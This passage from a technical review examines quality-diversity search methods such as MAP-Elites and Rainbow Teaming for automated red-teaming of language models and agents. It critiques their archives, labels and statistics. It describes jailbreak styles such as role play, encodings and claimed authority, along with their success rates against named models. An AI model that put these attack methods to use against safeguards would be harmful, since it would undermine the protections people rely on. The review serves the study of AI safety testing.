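| Filed correctly | false outage report, 0.30 | real outage, 0.25 | 2/9 | 0.55 |
| Filed wrongly | stock message, 0.10 | false outage report, 0.30 | 2/9 | 0.40 |

After the error, the archive no longer contains a real outage. Yet coverage hasn't changed and the QD-score has gone up, so the search appears to have made progress. If the tester refiled both elites correctly, they would compete for the same cell, leaving a coverage of 1/9 and a QD-score of 0.30. Because of the error, the search would also discard a later real outage with quality 0.28, even though it would be the most damaging outage found so far.

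*Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with walking robots. A faulty sensor reports that a robot walks on three legs when it uses all four. The robot is faster than any that really walk on three legs, so it replaces them all.

Even rare sorting errors can leave the wrong kind of scenario in a cell where serious failures are hard to find, because MAP-Elites keeps the highest-scoring scenario in each cell. Suppose every false outage report scores higher for damage than any real outage, and the sorter files 2% of these reports as outages. After 100 false reports, the chance that at least one has reached the outage cell is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, and no real outage can then displace it.

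Rechecking the elites helps if the errors are random. Flageat and colleagues use a quarter of each round's evaluations for this. Their method removes some elites from the archive, runs them again and refiles them using all the results so far. Each cell holds up to eight candidates, so another can replace an elite that turns out to belong elsewhere.

To check a finished archive, Flageat and Cully run every elite 512 times and refile it by the median result. For Rainbow Teaming's 100 prompts, that would take 51,200 responses, while a search of 2,000 iterations can be done with 32,000. Repetition also doesn't correct consistent errors, such as a model mistaking every report of an outage for an outage.

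### How often language models get the label right

Few studies have directly measured how often a model's labels match people's. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, two people gave a text the same label 73% of the time, and the model's label matched a person's equally often. When the two people agreed, the model's label matched theirs 82% of the time. In *The Art of the Jailbreak*, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) used a majority vote of six small models to categorise attacks. The majority label matched individual annotators' labels in 54–65% of cases, and matched both annotators' labels in 71% of the cases where they agreed.

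So even on cases clear enough for two people to agree, the models were wrong 18% and 29% of the time, far more than the 2% in the example above. The models were either old or small, so current ones may well do better. Some errors are probably consistent, though. *Stable-GFlowNet* reports that attacks from another category of harm were mostly labelled as violent crime.

It's harder to say how often a mutator writes what its cell requires, because the two best figures seem to conflict. In Samvelyan and colleagues' archives for four targets, 90% to 96% of the prompts led to a response harmful in the required way when each prompt had four attempts. But the classifiers that Wang and colleagues used found Rainbow Teaming's prompts in only 40% to 66% of the cells.

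Samvelyan and colleagues used the less strict test, a yes-or-no question about one type of harm, so advice on breaking into a bank's computers could count as both fraud and cybercrime. Wang and colleagues put each prompt in the one cell that fitted best and also checked the style. Mutators probably follow the type of harm fairly well and the style less well, but no study has tested the two separately.

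Wang and colleagues' check with a second style judge doesn't give an error rate either, because two judges could disagree about many prompts and still fill nearly the same cells.

### When a scenario fits several cells

A prompt can use slang and role play at the same time, and Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. With prescribed descriptors, nearly the same prompt can therefore fill several cells. For this reason, they filter out prompts that resemble their parents. Without the filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the archive became more repetitive, with self-BLEU rising from 0.42 to 0.79. A tester who looked only at coverage and success rate would have preferred the unfiltered archive.

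A measured descriptor puts each text in only one cell, so an exact copy can't count twice. But if two styles fit equally well, the choice between them is arbitrary. QDRT's style judge divides its probability among 11 styles, so a prompt that is equally slang and role play gets at most 0.5 for either. Its reward is at most half that of an equally harmful prompt written purely in one style, so training steers the attackers away from mixing styles, even where mixtures work best.

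A tester could instead make each style a separate yes-or-no feature. This would remove the ambiguity, but 11 features have 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, and with 14 types of harm the grid would need 28,672 cells.

### When the descriptor nearly determines the scenario

Mouret and Clune point out that if a search can move directly from one combination of features to another, MAP-Elites is unnecessary and the tester can try every combination.

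*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) comes close to this situation. A program builds each prompt from templates, without a language model. It combines one of six strategies, such as role play, with one of six encodings (five disguise the text and one leaves it plain). The archive sorts prompts by strategy, encoding and length, with six values each, giving 216 cells. The program sets the strategy and encoding itself, so the sorting errors described above can't occur for those two features.

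For three of the four targets, the search ran for 30 generations of 30 prompts, or 900 queries. It filled 36 of the 216 cells, and coverage stopped growing after about 20 generations. The best score was 0.8 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 1.0 for a small coding model without dedicated safety training, for which the search ran for only 20 generations.

But there are only 36 combinations of strategy and encoding, so the same 900 queries could have tested each one 25 times. The prompts can also include a second strategy, which raises the number of combinations to 6 × 7 × 6 = 252, still few enough to test each three times. The prompts also vary in other ways, such as the persona, and a search could help choose among these variations. Mitra doesn't compare the search with a plain list or with random combinations, so the study gives no evidence that the search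 helped.

The labels are also imprecise. The archive does not use an attack's second strategy, although some of the best attacks on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini had one. "Encoding" is both one of the six strategies and a separate feature, and the "multi-turn" strategy consists of a single message.

The scores also have problems. The judge only checks for typical refusal phrases, and Mitra estimates from 50 responses that it is wrong about 12% of the time. Every prompt contains the same vague request for something harmful, so a compliant answer may not be harmful. The description of the method defines scores of 0, 0.4 and 1, but not the 0.8 that two of the models reached. The workshop abstract of the same title describes Claude's 0.4 as robust refusal, while the full paper calls these responses ambiguous.

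### The study of four Gemma generations

Mitra's follow-up, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, fixes several of these problems. It replaces the vague request with 400 specific ones from HarmBench, and a language model judges whether each response is harmful. Type of harm replaces length as the third feature. The grid has room for eight types, but HarmBench has only seven, so 36 of the 288 cells can never be filled.

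The search has more to do here, because each cell allows about 57 different requests on average. Still, there are only 6 × 6 × 400 = 14,400 combinations of strategy, encoding and request, so trying all of them would have taken 44% more evaluations than the 10,000 in each run.

Mitra ran the search three times on each model. The first two rows of the table give averages over the elites, and the last row comes from sending each model the 400 requests without any attack.

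| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elites with a harmful response | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Elites without a refusal | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Plain requests with a harmful response | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

The study attributes the 8 to 22 percentage point difference between the first and last rows to evolution. This comparison isn't fair, because each elite is the best of about 40 attempts and each plain request had only one. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, picking the best of 40 would give a success rate of 33% without any evolution.

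There is better evidence that Gemma 3 was less safe than Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. It had a higher rate than either in every run, but with three runs per model, a standard significance test can't produce a p-value below 0.10. The first version of the study reported p-values of about 0.03 because of a programming error, and it counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success. The current version corrects both. The strongest evidence may be the test with plain requests, which didn't need an archive. About 45 of 400 requests led to a harmful response from Gemma 3, compared with 21 from Gemma 2 and 18 from Gemma 4.

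The archive adds a breakdown by type of harm. The success rate for cybercrime fell from 83% on Gemma 3 to 2% on Gemma 4, while the rate for misinformation fell only from 80% to 53%. Some other rates are very unstable. For copyright, the three runs on Gemma 4 gave 3%, 69% and 3%.

These types describe only the request. A response counts as a success if the judge labels it harmful, even if it is unrelated to the request, so a success filed under copyright could be some other kind of harm. The judge's labels are also uncertain. A larger model reviewed 46 responses that the judge had labelled harmful and gave the same label to 34, including 18 of 21 for cybercrime but only 5 of 10 for copyright.

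## Whether descriptors counteract mode collapse

Wrong labels would matter less if the grid still forced the search to try different things. That is the usual argument for combining quality-diversity search with a language model, and it has four premises:

1. A language model that keeps rewriting its own output settles into a few forms.
2. Scenarios compete only within their cell, so one successful form can't displace all the others.
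3. An instruction that names a cell makes the mutator write things it would not otherwise write.
4. Different cells hold different failures.

If all four premises are true, a full archive is a varied collection of failures. The last one matters most to a tester and has the weakest support.

Gurkan and colleagues ran mutation chains without selection, and the results are good evidence that mutators produce less varied outputs under those conditions. But those mutators rewrote small programs, so it is unclear how much variety a current model loses when it rewrites attacks.

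### How one attack can spread through an archive

Tanveer (2026), in *LEVI*, explains how cells are supposed to counteract mode collapse. LEVI is a search method for programs and prompts that sends about 90% of its mutations to a small, cheap language model. Small models tend to repeat common patterns, but the archive discards their near-copies because they land in cells that are already full. Tanveer calls this "harmless redundancy". For the remaining mutations, LEVI gives a larger model strong solutions from several distant cells and asks it to write one that belongs to none of their families.

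Near-copies don't harm the archive, but they waste model calls. If nine in ten mutations were near-copies, a search with 2,000 calls would make only 200 attempts at something new.

The argument also assumes that a near-copy lands in the same cell as the original. LEVI computes its descriptors from features of the finished program, such as the number of loops or the running time, so a near-copy usually lands in the same cell. But Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before the mutator writes the prompt, so a near-copy can compete in any of the 100 cells.

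A simple model shows what could happen. Suppose one attack beats every other attack in every cell, and its wording survives each rewriting mostly intact. If k of the 100 cells already hold a version of it, a random parent is one of these versions with probability k/100, and a random destination is a cell without it with probability (100 − k)/100. The attack gains a cell when both happen, so the expected number of candidates before it fills the archive is

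Σₖ 1 / [(k/100) · ((100 − k)/100)] ≈ 1,035

where k runs from 1 to 99. A full run of Rainbow Teaming tries at least 32,000 prompts. Real attacks don't win every comparison, but Rainbow Teaming also prefers weak cells as destinations, which would speed up the spread. So competition within cells slows down such an attack but doesn't stop it. If the search measured the style of each finished prompt, an attack that depends on one style could fill at most the ten cells for that style.

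### Rainbow Teaming without its similarity filter

Something similar happened when Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter that discards prompts too similar to their parents. They ran the search three times with the filter and three times without it.

| | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.15 | 0.39 |
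| BERTScore | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

In every row except the first, a higher number means more repetition. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and BERTScore compares texts by a language model's numerical representations of their words. The compression ratio is the size of the archive's text divided by its size after compression with a standard program.

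Samvelyan and colleagues explain that without the filter, the search reuses very effective prompts in multiple cells. This is strong evidence against the premise that different cells hold different failures. The versions with and without the filter had the same grid and gave the mutator the same instructions, but the unfiltered archive compresses twice as well, which indicates more repetition. Much of the variety in Rainbow Teaming's archives therefore comes from the filter, which doesn't need a grid.

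The higher success rate doesn't help most testers. Copying a prompt that already works is an easy way to fill a difficult cell, but the developer learns little from the copy. The exception, as Samvelyan and colleagues note, is a tester who wants a single failure that works for every category.

The filter also misses some repetition, because it never compares two children of the same parent with each other, and a prompt can return to its grandparent's wording in two steps. Two-step cycles were common in the chains that Gurkan and colleagues studied. Even so, the filter nearly halved self-BLEU.

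### What the instruction adds

Two results from earlier sections support the premise that naming a cell changes what the mutator writes. GPT-4 wrote limericks only when the instruction asked for them, and fine-tuning QDRT's attackers with cell names raised their coverage by 9 to 15 percentage points.

Rainbow Teaming's comparison with PAIR suggests the same thing. On the 100 requests from JailbreakBench, Rainbow Teaming's prompts had a self-BLEU of 0.51, while PAIR's had 0.74 with the same mutator. Only Rainbow Teaming used a list of attack styles. But PAIR also produced twice as many prompts, which tends to raise self-BLEU, and it refines one attack repeatedly, which keeps much of the wording. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the instruction.

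All five methods in *T-MAP* write prompts for named cells of the same grid, so comparing them holds the instruction constant. Borrowing successful prompts from other cells, as in Rainbow Teaming, still made the wording more repetitive than writing one fresh prompt per cell (self-BLEU of 0.45 versus 0.33). *T-MAP* suggests that rewriting a parent prompt directly for a new cell makes the prompts converge.

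Yet the agent's behaviour became more varied. The Rainbow-style search found about twice as many distinct successful action sequences as repeated fresh prompts with the same budget. Most of this gain probably comes from more successes, since borrowing raised the share of elites that succeeded from 10.0% to 32.5%.

### An archive against methods without one

*Manifold of Failure* compares MAP-Elites with attack methods that have no archive. The MAP-Elites grid has 625 cells and covers two features of the prompt. One is how indirect the request is, from a plain question to a metaphor or hypothetical scenario. The other is how much authority the writer claims, from none to that of an administrator or expert. GPT-5-Mini scores each prompt on both features from 0 to 1.

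For quality, two other models rate the target's response for ten categories of harm, and only the highest rating counts:

Q(p) = max over c of score_c(p)

A response that gets 0.2 for fraud and 0.9 for malware has quality 0.9. The grid has no feature for the category of harm.

The search starts from 100 prompts and runs for 15,000 iterations, choosing parents at random from the filled cells. Half of the mutations shift a prompt along one of the two features. The other half change it in other ways, such as rephrasing it or combining it with another prompt.

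The main baselines are PAIR and TAP, which works like PAIR but explores several branches at once and drops the weak ones. Each method had 15,000 queries. PAIR and TAP have no archive, so their coverage is based on the grid cells their prompts would fall in. A cell counts as failing if its best prompt has quality above 0.5. Each entry gives coverage and then the number of failing cells.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
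|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5.3%, 30 | 0.8%, 3 | 9.0%, 0 |
| TAP | 41.8%, 255 | 25.6%, 68 | 30.1%, 0 |
| PAIR | 61.4%, 291 | 63.2%, 73 | 58.6%, 0 |
| MAP-Elites | 63.0%, 370 | 36.3%, 146 | 72.3%, 0 |

The table leaves out GCG, a method that uses the target model's gradients, because its reported figures can't be right. On Llama-3-8B, the figures list 173 failed cells among the cells GCG filled, but it filled only 45 (7.2% of the grid).

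On Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites filled 394 cells and PAIR filled 384, even though PAIR had no instruction to vary indirection or authority. Perhaps any attacker tries many levels of both, since disguising a request and claiming authority are common ways to attack a model. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 395 cells and MAP-Elites filled 227, but only half as many of PAIR's cells failed.

These results don't fit the usual argument very well, because it credits the archive with breadth. On two of the three targets, MAP-Elites had about the same breadth as PAIR or much less. Its advantage there was that more of the cells it filled were failures, with 94% on Llama-3-8B and 64% on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 76% and 18% for PAIR. Only on GPT-5-Mini did it cover clearly more of the grid, and no method found a failure there. (Every method peaked at exactly 0.50 on that target, so the ceiling may come from the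 way the study combines the judges' votes and confidence scores.)

Even the difference in failing cells is uncertain, because *Manifold of Failure* gives no error margins for this comparison. It does give them for shorter searches on five other models, with three runs each. On two Claude models, the standard deviation was less than 1 percentage point for coverage and less than 2 for the number of failing cells. On Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, the standard deviations were 13 and 15 percentage points for coverage, and 77 and 84 for the number of failing cells. If GPT-OSS-20B varied that much, a gap of 73 failing cells could easily be due to chance.

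The study also replaced its quality measure with a toxicity classifier, which misses harmful advice given in a neutral tone. The number of failing cells fell from 370 to 288 on Llama-3-8B and from 146 to 103 on GPT-OSS-20B, but coverage changed by only about 1 percentage point. Coverage therefore barely depends on how well the search recognises failures.

### One failure in many cells

*Manifold of Failure* gives another reason to doubt that different cells hold different failures. It proposes that failures form connected regions, called attraction basins, where varied prompts lead to similar failures. If that is right, neighbouring cells will often hold the same failure.

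In the extreme case, Llama-3-8B, the study counts 370 failing cells as distinct vulnerability niches but also describes the whole grid as "a single, massive attraction basin". A developer might fix a single weakness that appears in 370 cells with one repair, but 370 separate weaknesses could need hundreds. The archive can't show which description is right because it records only the style of the prompt and the severity of the response.

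The map of GPT-OSS-20B is more informative because it shows the model's failures in separate patches, with severity changing abruptly at certain levels of claimed authority. A developer could investigate why the model responds differently at those levels. However, cells in different patches could share a cause, and prompts in the same patch could produce different kinds of harm.

The same problem can arise with agents, which is why *T-MAP* counts action sequences and doesn't rely on coverage alone.

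### Circular measures of diversity

Many studies also measure diversity on the same features that the search tries to vary, which makes coverage less convincing as evidence against mode collapse. In *Manifold of Failure*, half of the mutations shift prompts along the two features, and coverage then measures how widely the prompts spread along them. GPT-5-Mini both makes mutations and scores the features, so an error in how it interprets "authority" could affect both in the same way. The study's five main measures all come from the grid and the quality scores, and none compares the wording of the prompts or the content of the responses.

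QDRT's gains in coverage have the same limitation, since its training rewards prompts for matching the types and styles that coverage counts.

Full coverage shows that the search followed its instructions, which may be enough for a tester who wants an attack for each type of harm. But it can't show that the search has overcome mode collapse, because an archive of 100 variations on one trick would also have full coverage.

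An independent measure avoids the circularity, but it has to measure the right property. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) compares programs both by their code and by what they do. The programs, called warriors, play Core War, a game in which they share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make one another crash. In each round of the search, MAP-Elites evolves a new warrior against the winners of earlier rounds, using GPT-4.1 mini as the mutator.

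Kumar and colleagues ran this search 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written warrior. To describe a warrior's behaviour, they recorded its results against each of 317 other human-written warriors. Over the rounds, the winners from different runs behaved more and more alike, but their code stayed as varied as before.

The comparison covers only the winners of separate runs, so it doesn't show mode collapse within an archive. The trend was also weak, and became visible only across many runs. Kumar and colleagues interpret it as convergence towards a good general strategy, since later warriors also beat or tied with more of the human-written ones. Still, the comparison shows that different texts can do much the same thing. The Rainbow-style search in *T-MAP* shows the opposite, with more repetitive prompts but more varied actions. Judging by overlap in wording can therefore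 overstate or understate how many different failures a search has found.

### A test that would isolate the descriptors

The existing comparisons also can't show what the descriptors contribute, because most of them never remove the grid. The two simpler versions of Rainbow Teaming keep the 100 cells, and the mutator still receives the type of harm and the style, so they test the value of old prompts and of moving them between cells, but not the value of the descriptors. The trivia experiment and the methods in *T-MAP* have the same limitation. *Manifold of Failure* compares its search with random prompts, but that comparison removes mutation and selection along with the grid.

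Kumar and colleagues came closer to testing this directly. Their grid sorts warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, both of which the simulator measures. When they replaced the grid with a single cell, the search produced significantly weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

This is good evidence that an archive helps a search find strong solutions. But a single cell holds only one warrior, so every mutation of a stored warrior starts from the current best, whereas the full grid offers many different parents. The loss in performance could come from removing the descriptors or from storing fewer warriors. The test also did not measure variety.

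A better baseline would store as many solutions as the grid does. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* included such a baseline, which kept the 100 highest-quality texts, and the archive had a higher QD-score. However, that score used the archive's own features, so the result is partly circular.

A controlled experiment would need to separate two things that descriptors do. They tell the mutator what to write, and they decide which scenarios compete with each other. Four versions of the search could test every combination:

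| | New scenario competes in the cell it fits | New scenario competes in a random slot |
|---|---|---|
| Mutator receives a type and style | full method | instruction only |
| Mutator receives no type or style | sorting only | neither |

Each version would store up to 100 scenarios and use the same mutator, target, judge, starting prompts and number of model calls. A classifier would sort the finished scenarios in the left column into cells, so that a prompt that ignored its instruction couldn't fill a cell it didn't belong in. The similarity filter would have to be either on or off in all four versions.

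If the versions in the left column found more kinds of failure, separate competition would be useful in its own right. If "instruction only" did as well as the full method, a tester could drop the grid and give the mutator a random type and style each time. That may be enough, since in the poetry experiment GPT-4 did about as well with a random genre and tone and no parent poem.

The outcome has to be something that none of the versions optimises. For agents, it could be the number of distinct action sequences that cause harm. For chatbots, people could group the harmful responses by what went wrong, without knowing which search produced them. The comparison should use the same number of successes from each archive, for example 50, because a search with more successes has more chances to include something different.

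The experiment also needs repeated runs, more than the three per model in Mitra's study of Gemma. With four runs per version, the lowest possible p-value from a standard rank test is 0.03, which requires every run of one version to beat every run of the other. Four runs of each of four versions at Rainbow Teaming's scale would take at least 512,000 prompts, so a smaller grid and shorter runs would be more practical.

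### Several mutators instead of one

An archive can only store what the mutator writes, so if the mutator almost never produces a certain kind of attack, sorting its output more carefully won't help. A tester could instead use several mutators that tend to produce different kinds of attacks.

Variety can also come from the task. In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written opponents. The evolved warriors were specialists. On average, one beat or tied with only 27.9% of the human-written warriors, but 96.3% of the human-written warriors lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. This took 294 separate searches of 1,000 iterations each, all with the same mutator.

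*DEI* extends the Core War search and compares three arrangements of mutators with nearly the same total number of model calls. In the simplest, one model makes 250 calls per round. In the other two, four searches run in parallel with 62 calls each, using either four copies of one model or four different models (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5).

The four searches keep separate archives but exchange their best warriors after each round. A warrior from another search becomes a new opponent and enters the archive if its cell is empty. At the end, *DEI* merges the four archives and keeps the best warrior in each cell. The last column of the table shows the QD-score divided by coverage, scaled so that the result for one model is 1.

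| Mutators | Coverage | QD-score | Relative quality per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 63.0% | 20.46 | 1.00 |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 | 1.56 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 | 1.75 |

Running four copies of the same model did not increase coverage, while running four different models raised it by about 18 percentage points over a single model. (A caption in the paper gives the highest final QD-score to the four copies, which contradicts these figures and the main text.)

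The exchanged warriors also suggest that different models tend to produce different kinds of warriors. When the four searches used different models, 42% to 48% of the warriors each search received fell into cells that were empty in its own archive. When all four used the same model, this share was 9% to 14% for three of the models and 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Coverage is again measured on the same features that the search uses. This circularity is less serious here than in *Manifold of Failure*, because a simulator measures the features and the mutators are not told to reach a particular cell. The QD-score is harder to interpret, because a warrior's quality depends on its opponents, which differ across the three arrangements.

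*DEI* tested the best warriors against a fixed set of human-written warriors not used in the search. The table gives the share of these opponents that the best warriors beat or tied, averaged over the runs.

| Model | Alone | With three copies of itself | With three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.825 | 0.850 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.767 |
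| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.650 | 0.538 | 0.700 |

The mixed group did best for all four models, but the differences are mostly small. The one-standard-deviation ranges in the last two columns overlap for every model except Claude Haiku 4.5. The evidence that different mutators produce more varied warriors is therefore better than the evidence that they produce stronger ones.

The coverage figures for one model and for four copies seem to be averages over the models. A mixed group could beat that average simply because it includes the best model, and *DEI* doesn't report coverage for each model separately. Comparing the mixed group with the best single model would be a stricter test. All three arrangements use the same grid, so the experiment can't show whether different mutators could replace descriptors or only add to them.

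QDRT's coverage barely rose when it added attackers built on the same small model, which fits the idea that differences between mutators matter more than their number.

Nobody has shown that DEI's gain carries over from Core War to attacks on language models. A mutator for attacks must not refuse to write them, and *T-MAP* attributes part of its success to the relatively weak safety training of its mutator, DeepSeek-V3.2. A tester who wants four different mutators may therefore have fewer models to choose from than the designers of a Core War search. A model that refuses some types of harm would also leave the cells for those types empty, however varied its other attacks were.

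## Whether the choice of descriptors limits which failures are found

Using several mutators widens what a search can write, but the grid still determines what it keeps. Samvelyan and colleagues list this among Rainbow Teaming's limitations, since people choose the features and categories in advance and the search can't change them. The archive has no axis for how detailed a harmful response is, for example. A failure can go missing from such a search in three ways:

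1. The mutator never writes the scenario, because no cell describes it.
2. The mutator writes the scenario, but the search discards it because a stronger one holds its cell.
3. The archive keeps the scenario, but nobody recognises it as a different kind of failure.

### Scenarios that the mutator never writes

A missing cell can prevent a scenario from being generated only if the cells influence what the mutator writes, and in standard MAP-Elites they barely do. The mutator in *Evolution through Large Models* received the same few instructions regardless of which cells were empty, so the grid influenced later mutations only by determining which programs remained as parents.

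When descriptors are prescribed, as in Rainbow Teaming, Ruby Teaming, RainbowPlus and T-MAP, each grid cell is effectively an instruction to the mutator. No instruction mentions a style of attack that has no cell, but the mutator can still use that style unprompted, so a missing cell makes such attacks rarer without ruling them out. If one candidate in 10,000 uses an unlisted style, a Rainbow Teaming run of 32,000 candidates produces at least one with probability 1 − 0.9999³²⁰⁰⁰, or about 96%. If the rate is one in 100,000, the probability is only 27%. A missing cell therefore matters most for attacks that the mutator rarely writes on its own.

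QDRT is more restrictive because it trains its attackers to match the listed styles. If an attack uses an unlisted style and the style judge gives all 11 listed styles equal probability, the reward can't exceed 1/11, or about 0.09, however harmful the response is. In practice, the judge may assign the attack to the most similar listed style, and the attack can then still get a high reward.

### A slow failure that loses its cell

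A search that keeps a single elite per cell, such as Rainbow Teaming, T-MAP or MADRID, discards a failure when a stronger one falls in the same cell.

The archive in the marketplace example sorts scenarios by the cause of the disturbance and the number of agents first affected. Suppose the search finds two new scenarios, both starting with a false message to one agent. In one, the message reports that a supplier has gone bankrupt. The agent warns the others, they all rush to the same competitor, and 60% of orders fail, nearly all within the first hour. In the other, the message slightly understates delivery times. Trade looks normal at first, but the agents pass on the wrong figure and keep ordering too late, and 45% of orders eventually fail.

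Both scenarios belong in the cell (false message, 1), so the archive keeps only the panic, regardless of which was found first. It loses the slow failure, the second most damaging scenario found so far, but keeps the real outage, which scores only 0.25, because the outage has a cell to itself. Losing the slow failure could hurt the developer, because a rule that suspends trading when many orders fail within an hour would stop the panic, but the slow failure might never trigger it.

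If the panic came first, the search also never mutates the slow failure, so it may never generate the scenarios that would have descended from that failure.

A tester could change the archive in several ways:

| Archive | Cells | What happens to the slow failure |
|---|---|---|
| Original grid | 9 | loses to the panic |
| Extra axis for time (early or late) | 18 | gets its own cell |
| Two best scenarios per cell | 9 | stays until another scenario in the cell beats it |
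| Second archive, sorted by time only | 9 + 2 | stays until a stronger late failure of any kind appears |

With the time axis, the archive holds three failures and its QD-score rises from 0.85 to 1.30, but coverage falls from 2/9 to 3/18 because the number of cells doubles. A tester who compared the two grids by coverage would choose the one without the time axis, which lost the slow failure. Time also has to be a measured descriptor, because how quickly orders fail depends on the agents, even when the mutator tries to write a slow failure.

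Keeping two scenarios per cell is simpler but less reliable, because a reworded panic scoring 0.55 would replace the slow failure. In the variant that Pugh and colleagues tested, a losing candidate has a 30% chance of taking the second slot. The slow failure could enter the cell this way, but each later loser would have the same chance of replacing it, so on average it would be replaced after three or four more losers. It may last long enough to produce offspring, but probably not to appear in the final archive. RainbowPlus keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold, so it would keep the slow failure if the threshold were low enough.

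*Loreley* (2026), a system that evolves whole code repositories, keeps up to eight programs per cell and drops a program only if another is better overall on several objectives. A search that scored both damage and delay this way could keep the panic and the slow failure in the same cell.

With a second archive, each scenario competes separately in both. The slow failure loses in the first archive but wins the cell for late failures in the second. However, the second archive has only one cell for all late failures, so a slow outage scoring 0.20 would lose in both.

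### How quickly the grid grows

Each new axis multiplies the number of cells by its number of values. Suppose a tester adapts Rainbow Teaming's grid to a group of agents by adding axes with five values each, and keeps the budget at 32,000 candidates:

| Axes | Cells | Candidates per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm, style of attack | 100 | 320 |
| … and time until the failure | 500 | 64 |
| … and number of agents affected | 2,500 | 13 |
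| … and main tool used | 12,500 | 2.6 |

With fewer than three candidates per cell, the search has hardly any chance to improve an elite. Roboticists can use larger grids because their simulations take little compute. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) described a six-legged robot by six features with five values each, which gave 15,625 cells. MAP-Elites needed 20 million simulated trials to fill about 13,000 of them.

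Adding descriptors may also make serious failures rarer among the cells. *AutoQD* (2025) found that the share of high-quality solutions fell as the number of descriptor dimensions rose from one to four. It explains this with a simple model in which a fixed share ε of the values on each axis allows good solutions, so the share of good cells with n axes is εⁿ. If ε is one half, 50% of cells are good with one axis and about 6% with four.

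Separate archives grow much more slowly than a combined one, because their cell counts add rather than multiply. Two grids of 1,024 cells each have 2,048 cells in total, while a single grid combining their axes would have more than a million. Pugh and colleagues therefore rule out the combined grid for MAP-Elites and keep two separate ones.

Samvelyan and colleagues suggest adding features or categories, or storing several prompts per cell, so that one run can return more prompts. Of these changes, only adding features or categories would also sort the failures into more kinds.

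### Failures that nobody recognises

Even if the archive keeps the slow failure, the tester may not notice that it is slow. This can happen with any algorithm if the labels don't show the difference and the tester looks only at labels and scores. In MADRID, for example, people discovered the offside passes and own goals only by watching the positions.

Storing more prompts in each cell preserves failures that would otherwise be discarded, but it also makes them harder to notice. A person can read 100 elites, but RainbowPlus stored thousands of prompts for a single target.

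One argument for fixed grids is that explicit axes make omissions visible. Anyone can read the labels of the marketplace archive and object that time is missing, whereas a search that only rewards novelty has no such list. A grid can also reveal a gap before any test runs. Yadav deleted the 24-hour cancellation rule from an airline agent's instructions, and the grid alone showed that none of the 90 generated tests was traced to that rule.

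This advantage doesn't make the tests better. Of the 50 handwritten tasks for the same agent, 13 did involve the rule. A missing axis is also harder to notice than a missing row. Anyone could find the missing row by comparing the grid's list of requirements with the agent's original instructions, but nothing in the grid showed that it lacked an axis for transfers to a human. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) accordingly limits its claims about coverage to its own 5 × 5 grid.

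### Finding failures that the axes don't describe

The quality measure, rather than the axes, defines what counts as a failure, and it is usually computed from the whole outcome. This is how Fontaine and Nikolaidis's search found the case where the bottles stood in line, even though it had no axis for that.

Yadav's test of a retail agent gives similar evidence. None of the generated tasks was about transferring a customer to a human, yet when Yadav told the agent to transfer everyone, its pass rate according to a language-model judge fell by 20 percentage points. The main score, which also used automatic checks of the final result, fell by only 10 points, too little to count as a detection.

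This reply depends on the quality measure detecting the failure. If the purchasing agents filled every order at three times the normal price, quality measured as the share of failed orders would be zero. Adding price as a descriptor could preserve this failure, because the scenario might fill an empty cell even with a quality of zero.

Stepping stones can also lead to scenarios that nobody foresaw. *Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (2020), which generates rooms for a video game, describes each room by seven features. With all seven as axes, the grid had 78,125 cells and the search explored an average of 51.7% of each feature's range. With only two as axes, the average across all seven features was 38.7% in one test and 43% in another. Much of the variety therefore appeared in features that weren't axes, although these averages include the two that were.

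### Descriptors that lead to good solutions

Pugh, Soros and Stanley tested directly how a search driven by one descriptor performs on another. They call a descriptor aligned with quality if finding new values for it tends to lead to better solutions. In a maze, a robot's final position is aligned, because a search that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit. The direction the robot faces is not aligned, because the robot can turn every way without getting closer to the exit.

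*Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (2015) found that the algorithms' performance depends on how well the descriptors align with the measure of quality. In a simple maze, searches with unaligned descriptors were often slower to find acceptable solutions. But the study scored each search only on its own descriptor, so it couldn't show what a search finds along other axes.

*Quality Diversity* corrected this a year later by scoring every search on direction. It divided each trial into five parts and recorded whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west in each, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 cells. For scoring, it measured quality by how close the robot got to the exit along a route it could drive.

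The experiment compared 15 versions of the search. One selected only for a short straight-line distance to the exit. Ten combined one of five algorithms, including MAP-Elites, with either final position or direction as the descriptor, and the other four used both descriptors. Each version ran 20 times on each of three mazes, one small and two larger with more dead ends, for 900 runs in total.

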